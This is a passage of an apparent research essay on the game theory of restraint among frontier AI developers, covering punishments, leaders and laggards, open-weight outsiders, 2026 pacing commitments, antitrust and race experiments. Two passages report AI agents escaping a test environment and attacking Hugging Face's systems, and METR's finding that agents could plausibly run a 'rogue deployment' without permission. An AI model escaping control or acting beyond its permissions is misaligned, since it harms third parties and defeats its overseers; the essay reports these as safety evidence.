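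In the stopping game, the corresponding danger is false reassurance, because a firm that stops can't restart. Suppose a firm must decide whether to stop based on one report that its rival has stopped, and that the rival will never stop if the report is false. If the report is true, stopping is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.67. If it is false, stopping is worth 0.74 and racing 1.18. The firm should stop if it thinks the report has more than a 5% chance of being true. With the hazard at 0.55, that threshold rises to about 29%. Firms can therefore act on quite unreliable evidence of a rival's restraint when racing is dangerous enough, but they need better evidence the less dangerous they think racing is.

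## Punishments, unequal developers and outsiders

Evidence of a breach helps only if somebody will act on it. Developers have four main ways to punish a defector, which differ in how much they hurt the punisher.

| Punishment | Cost to the punisher | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Resume racing | Gives up the gains from restraint and shares any danger | Often, but both sides would gain by calling it off |
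| Stop sharing findings with the defector | Loses the defector's findings but protects its own lead | Usually |
| Refuse to sell it chips, computing or access to models | Loses sales | Doubtful if another supplier will step in |
| Report it to a regulator | Little, apart from closer scrutiny of itself | Yes, but the regulator decides whether a penalty follows |

Most of the models use only the threat of racing, the most expensive of the four.

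### The worst credible punishment

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed how to find the most cooperation that threats can support. Players punish any breach, large or small, by switching to the equilibrium that is worst for whoever committed it. If this threat can't deter a breach, no credible threat can. Ten developers would therefore need only eleven plans: the agreement itself and one punishment for each of them. If a developer tries to escape its punishment, the others can restart it.

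In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's, because permanent racing already holds a developer to 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself. The same is true in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* while the hazard stays at or below the upper cutoff, where Fudenberg and Koh show that mutual racing gives both firms their lowest equilibrium payoffs in every state.

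The linear capability game leaves room for harsher threats, because developers can race harder than they would choose to. If e is effort as a multiple of the normal racing effort, A's round payoff with x = 0.4 is

2e_A − e_A² − 0.8e_B

Suppose that after a breach both developers work at 1.4 times the racing effort for one round and then return to restraint. Each gets −0.28 in that round instead of 0.36, a loss of 0.64. Cheating gains 0.16, so the threat deters when δ is at least 0.16/0.64, or 1/4, whereas the threat of permanent racing required at least 1/2. A developer that eases off during the punishment also gains 0.16 but triggers another punishment round, so the same condition keeps the threat credible. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) describes how these two-phase punishments became central to the theory of cartels.

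Capability isn't dangerous in this game. If it were, a burst of extra-fast development would be a poor punishment, and developers who wanted to back a safety agreement with severe threats would need another kind.

### Why both sides might prefer to forgive

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can talk to each other may not carry out a punishment that hurts them both. If A cheats once, B can propose that they skip the punishment and resume cooperating. Both would gain, and if they believed cooperation was possible before the breach, they have no obvious reason to doubt it afterwards. But if A expects to be forgiven, the threat of punishment no longer deters it from cheating.

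The objection applies directly to a threat of racing towards a shared disaster. In the earlier example with a 20% hazard and final disasters, developers needed threats only when δ was between about 0.35 and 0.5. At δ = 0.45, pacing forever is worth 18.2 and mutual racing 13.75. If A races for a round and no disaster follows, each developer gains about 4.4 by forgiving. A that expects forgiveness values cheating at

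12 + 0.8 × 0.45 × 18.2 ≈ 18.5

which is more than 18.2, so it cheats. A higher hazard would make forgiving even more attractive, although it would also give developers more reason to pace without any threat.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation it could produce. Grim trigger fails this test. The penance from the section on false alarms, in which A paces while B races, can pass because it burdens only the offender. With the original payoffs, A gets 0 and B gets 5, so B has no reason to forgive A. One round of penance works when δ is at least 2/3. If a public lottery sets the length, penance works when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that renegotiation doesn't shrink the range of discount factors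 that can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which they note is unusual among games.

In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The one-round penance above doesn't depend on that proof, since its payoffs can be checked directly.

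Penance by pacing works much less well when racing is dangerous. At δ = 0.45 in the hazard example, A would get 4 while B raced, and about 10.5 in total if pacing then resumed. A can secure 13.75 by racing forever, so it refuses. B's racing exposes A to the hazard anyway, so A sees no point in losing business as well. A would accept this penance only if δ were above about 0.63, where the developers no longer need threats.

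### Punishments without a race

A financial penalty avoids this problem. Each developer could leave a deposit with a third party, which would pay it to the rival after a proven breach. The rival wouldn't want to waive the penalty because it would receive the money. In the example, a deposit of just over 1, about a tenth of a round's earnings from pacing, would deter even a developer that expected its rival to keep pacing.

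Voluntary fines are harder to rely on, because there must be a further punishment if the offender won't pay. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) study stochastic games in which players can pay each other. They find that simple equilibria can produce every perfect public equilibrium payoff, but these equilibria still use harsh punishments followed by a return to better terms.

Exclusion from shared findings is another option. In the gift example, sharing know-how adds 5 to the recipient's payoff and takes 2 from the giver's. Suppose a developer that withholds has to give for one round without receiving anything. In that round it gets −2 and its rival gets 5, instead of 3 each. The rival has no reason to forgive, and the penalty deters withholding when δ is at least 0.4, the same threshold as for permanent exclusion. If the rival stopped all exchange instead, both would lose and want to renegotiate.

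This penalty can also support restraint. The linked agreement from the section on sharing combined this exchange with the 20% hazard example in which developers lose only one round's earnings in a disaster. A developer that both raced and withheld gained 4. It would lose 5 by giving for one round without receiving, so the penalty deters cheating, and the offender will serve it, when 5δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.8. Under grim trigger on both promises, a cheat lost 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 in each later round, so the threat deterred cheating at a δ of only 4/(4 + 4.2), or 0.49. Developers who don't want to threaten each other with a race therefore have to be considerably more patient. A longer penalty wouldn't help, because below 0.8 the offender would refuse to serve even one round.

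Another reply is to discourage offers of forgiveness. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats these offers as moves in the game, so players can respond to one by switching to an outcome that harms the proposer and rewards the player that refuses. This can make wasteful punishments credible, but in an AGI race it would mean punishing a developer for proposing to end a dangerous race. Developers seem unlikely to agree to that in advance, and even less likely to carry it out.

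### Leaders and laggards

Renegotiation also limits how unequal an agreement can be. The punisher must do at least as well during the punishment as before it, which is difficult if the punisher already receives most of the profit. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two very patient firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than about 32% of it. If they compete on quantity, the minimum is a ninth, or about 11%.

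Even without renegotiation, a leader may have little to fear from a laggard. In the original table, mutual racing gave each developer 1, and the critical discount factor was 1/2. Suppose the leader is so far ahead that it still gets 2.5 when both race, while its other payoffs are unchanged. Its critical discount factor rises to

(5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8

If it gets 3 or more, the threat of racing can't restrain it at all.

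The laggard has the opposite problem, because equal speeds preserve its disadvantage. Suppose the leader earns 5 per round and the laggard 2 if they freeze their positions. A race gives the laggard a 40% chance of taking the lead if no disaster occurs. If d is the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, the laggard expects (1 − d) × 3.2 per round from a race, so it refuses the freeze whenever d is below 37.5%. The leader expects at most 3.8 per round from a race, so it prefers the freeze at any d.

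If the leader gave the laggard 1 per round, the laggard would accept once d exceeded about 6%, and the leader would still be better off than in a race. It is hard to make the leader's promise last, so Stafford and Trager considered technology sharing instead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models what a laggard does when there is no agreement. Two states compete for a decisive advantage, and in each round they can wait or try to deploy a technology. A more knowledgeable state can choose a less capable version that it understands better. Deployment is safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is the enmity between the states.

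In one example, an attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if a state uses the most capable version it can build, and a 1% chance if it uses a version one level below. Each state has a 1% chance per round of reaching the next level of knowledge. Suppose an attempt with the basic version ends the race 14% of the time, in either victory or disaster. The basic version is the best the laggard can build, so its attempt has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of victory.

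With an enmity of 0.9, the laggard tries anyway. It expects to lose the race if it waits, so a 14% chance of avoiding that loss is worth about 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126, more than the expected loss of 0.11 from disaster. The leader uses the safer version, but the chance of disaster is still about 41%. If the laggard had caught up, both would use the safer version and the chance would be about 7%. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7% whether it is behind or level.

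A leader with little business to lose may still have reason to fear a hostile laggard able to cause a disaster. That threat gives the laggard some bargaining power, but also gives the leader a reason to deploy sooner and end the race. A laggard too far behind to have a realistic chance is less dangerous, although it may become reckless as it starts to catch up.

Making the technology safer can have a similar effect. In another example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20% there is one in which both wait until they are level, then use the safer version. A finding that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the whole race more dangerous. In the model, lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

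Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies based on the current state of the race, so the countries in their model can't punish past behaviour. Their results are best read as describing the race developers would return to if an agreement failed. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to the idea of a reckless laggard, since participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

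### More than two developers

Adding developers doesn't necessarily raise the critical discount factor, which stayed at 1/2 for any number of developers in the linear capability game. Identifying who cheated is the harder problem. Abreu assigns each player its own punishment, which can't be used unless the members know whose to apply. If each of ten innocent developers has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm in each round, at least one does so in about 40% of rounds. If the members know only that somebody cheated, for example because more chips are in use than they have declared, the only punishment available is one that hits everyone. They would all gain by forgiving, so the renegotiation objection applies again.

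Exclusion also becomes harder to maintain. In the gift example, two developers who exchange know-how each gain 3 per round, so if a group expels A, any member can still gain 3 per round by quietly continuing to deal with it. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own definitions suit games with three or more players, because some players could renegotiate without the rest.

Severe punishments can also drive developers out of an agreement. Suppose a regulator wrongly penalises an honest developer in 5% of rounds. A penalty of 40 then lowers that developer's payoff by an average of 2 per round. This cancels its whole gain from mutual pacing in the original table, so it would do as well outside the agreement.

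### An outsider catches up

An outsider has promised nothing, so members can't deter it by threatening to end the agreement. Suppose two developers pace exactly on the safety threshold at speed g, while an outsider starts a distance Z below it and advances at speed 1. The distance shrinks at the rate 1 − g, so the outsider reaches the threshold after

Z/(1 − g)

With g = 1/2, an outsider that is four months of full-speed development behind gets there in eight months.

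Until then, the outsider adds no danger in Fudenberg and Koh's framework, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. If the outsider keeps racing past the threshold, all three developers face the hazard whatever the pair does. This example uses the yearly values from the section on delayed detection (α = 2, β = 1.95, r = 0.1 and a hazard of 5%) and ignores the business that the outsider takes from the pair. Once the outsider has passed the threshold, continuing to pace is worth 8 to each member of the pair and racing is worth 10. Both therefore race, although neither has broken its promise.

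Pacing for the first eight months still raises each member's payoff, valued at the start, to about 10.2, compared with 10 for racing immediately and 13.3 for pacing forever. If the members see each other's progress without delay, neither gains by racing early. With a detection lag, each has a reason to start racing before the outsider arrives, because the race that would punish it is coming anyway.

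The pair could delay the outsider or bring it into the agreement. If export controls or restricted access to models cut the outsider's speed to 0.75, it would reach the threshold in 16 months instead of eight. Raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.75 would have the same effect. If safety research moved as fast as the outsider, the outsider would never reach the threshold.

An outsider with the same payoffs and the same view of the hazard has no reason to slow down before it reaches the threshold, because racing below that point is safe. Once there, it would also prefer joint pacing and could join. An outsider that would never stop is a more serious problem.

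### Open-weight developers

Developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download are possible outsiders, and they are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 analysis, summarised in Japanese in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. *How far behind are open models?* reports a larger gap of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, which developers can't easily train for.

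If the leaders slowed from full speed to half speed, lags of two to ten months would give them roughly four to 20 months before open-weight developers caught up with their position on the threshold. The lag estimates compare released models, so the lag behind the leaders' internal models is probably longer. Open-weight developers might also slow down if they had fewer frontier models to learn from.

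Punishment is especially difficult once the weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since users can remove the safeguards and copy the model freely (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, 2026). Other developers can also build on the weights, so one release may create several new outsiders. Hardware limits how many can use the largest models. The suggested setup for Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 64 specialised chips (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, 2026).

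In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that some in the Trump administration wanted to put Chinese model makers on trade blacklists. It also said that unpredictable access to the leading American models was encouraging customers to adopt Chinese ones. Refusing business can therefore strengthen the outsiders it is meant to weaken. A blacklist might deter a developer from publishing its next model, but cloud companies not subject to it could keep selling access to the developer's current one.

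## What frontier developers can observe and enforce in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American developers said publicly that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training. No contract between developers to slow down is publicly known. In the models, such restraint lasts only if developers want to slow down anyway, or if rivals can see when a developer speeds up again and would respond.

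### Promises and endorsements

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement commits no company to anything, but it may affect expectations. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help if developers are in a stag hunt. But the signatories disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers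 a plan to a panicked response.

The same month gave developers new evidence about the hazard. About 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Holland & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. He proposed three steps:

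1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The replies came within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). So Anthropic and OpenAI committed to monitoring, which a developer could fully honour while still racing.

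On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, none of which limits how fast a company builds AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump* (2026) notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable.

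OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI paused frontier training during the summer (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) and says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research but moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, these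 steps slow the frontier and may also raise g, the speed of safety research.

Neither company made its pause conditional on what rivals did or threatened to resume racing if they didn't follow. The pauses look more like the hazard example, in which a developer paces to protect its own future, than like grim trigger. The closest thing to a conditional strategy is a market-leading developer's statement, quoted in Lawfare, that it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". A player in a stag hunt would respond the same way, and that response depends on being able to verify that the others have slowed or paused.

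### What rivals can see

Anyone can test a model the day it is released, but a release reveals little about what its developer is doing now. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Rivals can't tell from these releases whether Google slowed down after September, because it may have trained the models before then.

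A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects the public but also hides its progress from rivals. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026).

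For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR gave each company a private report and let the companies approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published one (backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). METR says it redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Rivals can learn about a shared danger from the published report, but very little about who is racing.

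Evaluators with continuous access could do more. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, which gives six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

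Also in November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is closer to what the repeated-game models require, because it concerns the rate of progress. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare (UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, 2026). One company's figures over time could still show its progress speeding up, provided it didn't change its method.

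| Signal | What rivals see | Delay | Noise, as evidence of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and benchmark scores | Everything released | Weeks or months after training, or indefinite if the developer withholds the model | Moderate, since a better method can look like a bigger training run |
| METR's risk report | The published version | About nine weeks after the assessment ended | High, since it assesses control of agents |
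| METR staff at Anthropic | What METR publishes | Depends on when METR publishes | Potentially low |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What they publish | The same, plus any delay OpenAI obtains | Depends on each assessor's scope |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures | All published figures | Depends on OpenAI | Low for changes at OpenAI, high for comparisons with others |
| Press reports on unreleased models | Everything reported | Unpredictable | High, since they rely on staff accounts |

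An evaluator inside a company may notice a change in its speed within days, but rivals can respond only once they learn of it. A nine-week delay would fall within the limit of three and a half months in Fudenberg and Koh's fast-growth example, but nobody yet publishes regular reports on every leading developer's speed. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

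Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that companies couldn't easily game. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) questions METR's independence because METR receives money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

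Evaluators could partly solve this by confirming only whether a developer had kept a simple rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be suitable, because METR staff could check it without revealing how the model works, though outsiders could not check it. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

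### What they exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement mostly covers safety findings and doesn't oblige members to share training methods.

Outsiders know much less about what members have exchanged. The clearest public case of direct cooperation is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the exercise covered only publicly released models, possibly because the companies feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. In the gift example's terms, c was small because neither company gave away much of its lead. The exercise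 is therefore weak evidence about whether they would share something that gave away more.

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and were reportedly working on an industry standards body (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, 2026). Signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set standards. Developers could punish a rival that cheats by excluding it from regular meetings, but no company has said that it would do so.

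### The cartel problem

Repeated-game models of mutual restraint came largely from the study of cartels, and US law may treat an agreement among developers to slow down as a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as bare restrictions on output, without weighing the reasons for them. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which compares benefits with harms. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement to slow down if a court puts it in the first group. Such an agreement is therefore much legally riskier than joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

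On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow improvements to competing products. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents, and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver.

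Developers in a repeated game can sustain restraint without a contract, which makes it hard to distinguish parallel conduct from an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. But when racing and pacing are both equilibria, developers need some way to settle on pacing, and the obvious way is to talk, which creates evidence of an agreement.

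Critics doubt that safety is the real motive for requesting an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, though they also propose a structure for safety talks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls the request a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

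Their suspicion fits the linear capability game well. In that model, restraint benefits both developers because it saves them effort, not because it averts danger. Reed Albergotti of Semafor makes a similar argument about real laboratories, whose costs rise steeply with each new model. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, although a favourable broker's rating and inclusion in a stock index came the same day. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, firms would want a pact to slow down only because of the danger. Outsiders cannot easily tell which model better describes the companies. One test would be whether they returned to full speed once safety research caught up, since a cartel would have no reason to.

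A shared safety standard could become a ceiling. European carmakers that had cooperated on emissions technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about a billion dollars in fines (Clubic, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, 2026). In the same article, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defends agreements that prevent a catastrophe, arguing that they increase output and promote competition.

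Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the legal risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research ventures rule-of-reason treatment but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to restrictions tied to a specific danger, with time limits and review. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats, which would help with sharing but not with pacing. Without new legislation, developers could ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026).

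### Who would punish a breach

Developers have few formal ways to punish a rival that speeds up. Amodei relies partly on reputation. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This rewards caution without a threat to race, but it probably works best for practices that recruits can see.

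For anything stronger, the executives want an outside enforcer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises their proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release. Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman wants a US-led international forum that uses access to frontier models and markets as leverage, which is a form of exclusion. Amodei has since asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

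The US government has so far offered little of this. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and rejected a slowdown, and two weeks later signed the voluntary accord, which leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law. At the signing, he still described the technology as a contest with "a winner and a loser" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, 2026). If the government sees the race as winner-take-all, developers can't count on it to punish one of them for going too fast.

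Chinese developers have joined none of these commitments, so they are outsiders as defined in the previous section. Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic had that lead and Chinese developers kept their pace, a full six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of it. He therefore wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with Beijing. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, 2026).

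The New Indian Express describes a tension here, citing a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, which cutting its chip supply doesn't achieve. Export controls could still provide more time by slowing the laggard down. To change the laggard's view of the danger, the United States would have to share evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could carry some of that evidence.

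## Evolutionary models and experiments with people and language models

In the models so far, developers calculate their best strategy and expect their rivals to do the same. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow simple rules, compare their payoffs with those of other players, and tend to copy whoever does better. Rules that produce higher payoffs therefore spread, even if no player understands why they work.

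### Rules that spread when they pay

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an early evolutionary model of an AI race between two developers. A developer that works safely needs W rounds to finish. One that ignores safety works s times as fast and saves a cost c per round. In each round the two share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its own earnings. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

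Each developer follows one of three rules. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying its rival's last choice. From time to time, one player compares itself with another and copies the other's rule with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings))

where β measures how strongly earnings influence copying. At β = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. Occasionally a player tries a rule at random.

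One rule tends to replace another if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two. Game theorists call such a rule risk-dominant.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If everyone is unsafe, developers finish s times as fast, so they earn more per round than safe developers unless p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But in an evenly split population, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize from every safe rival it meets. Safe development then spreads only if

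p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The table gives the thresholds for s = 1.5, b = 4 and c = 1, assuming nobody catches unsafe developers in the long race.

| Race | Developers earn more if all are safe | Always safe tends to replace always unsafe | Conditionally safe tends to replace always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | p above 33% | p above 78% | p above 78% |
| Long | p above 50% | p above 64% | p above 25% |

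When the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers in a short race would all earn more if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads. Copying the rival's last choice doesn't prevent this, because the unsafe developer gets ahead in the opening round and still wins the prize. With five teams instead of two, safe development spreads only when the probability of disaster is above 94%, since one unsafe team is enough to beat the rest.

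In a long race the prize hardly matters, and the problem can be reversed. When the risk of a setback is between 25% and 50%, conditional safety spreads although developers would earn more if everyone took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking. However, their measure of welfare counts only the developers' earnings. Their payoff table also assumes that a conditionally safe developer suffers no setbacks when facing an unsafe rival, although both are unsafe from the second round on. If both bore the same risk, the 25% threshold would rise to 50%, and safety would no longer spread where risk-taking pays more. Monitoring can bring this mismatch back. If unsafe developers are caught in half of all rounds, always being safe spreads at any level of risk, although unsafe development pays better when the risk is below 33%.

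These setbacks hurt only the developer that has them, whereas a disaster in most of the earlier models hurts every developer. In a variant where a setback also destroys the safe rival's earnings, the thresholds for short races don't change, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. In long races, the threshold for always being safe rises from 64% to 74% because, as in Tan's model, being safe is worth less when it doesn't protect the developer from a rival's setback.

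### What δ does in the laboratory

People in repeated dilemmas seem to use a small number of rules. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of participant: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Each type behaved similarly across experiments, but there were fewer defectors when the discount factor was higher.

In most such experiments, δ is the probability of another round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these studies, participants played many repeated games, each with a new random ending. The table shows the estimated share of participants who cooperate in the first round, for payoffs at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 1/3.

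| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people barely respond to δ. By the fifteenth, raising it from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 61 percentage points.

Exceeding the critical discount factor isn't enough to make people cooperate often. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, they cooperate about as rarely as in a one-round game. By the fifteenth game, 17% of participants cooperated in the opening round where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, 53% where it was, and 63% where it was also risk-dominant. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 but risk-dominant only from 0.6.

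The sucker's payoff affects cooperation in practice, even though it doesn't appear in the critical discount factor. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two treatments with δ = 0.875, but 86% cooperated in one and only about a third in the other, where players lost much more by cooperating with a defector. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation is more common when it requires less confidence in the other player. This suggests that reducing what an AI company loses by slowing down alone could help, even if the temptation to race and the punishment for racing stay the same.

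People respond more strongly to δ when they don't have to guess what another person will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants played against robots in a game where they should cooperate only if δ was above 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much steeper increase than when people play each other.

### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online participants play a version of the evolutionary model's race, with each participant running a company. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 0.2 chance of ending, so its expected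 length was nine rounds.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, and a player who did lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

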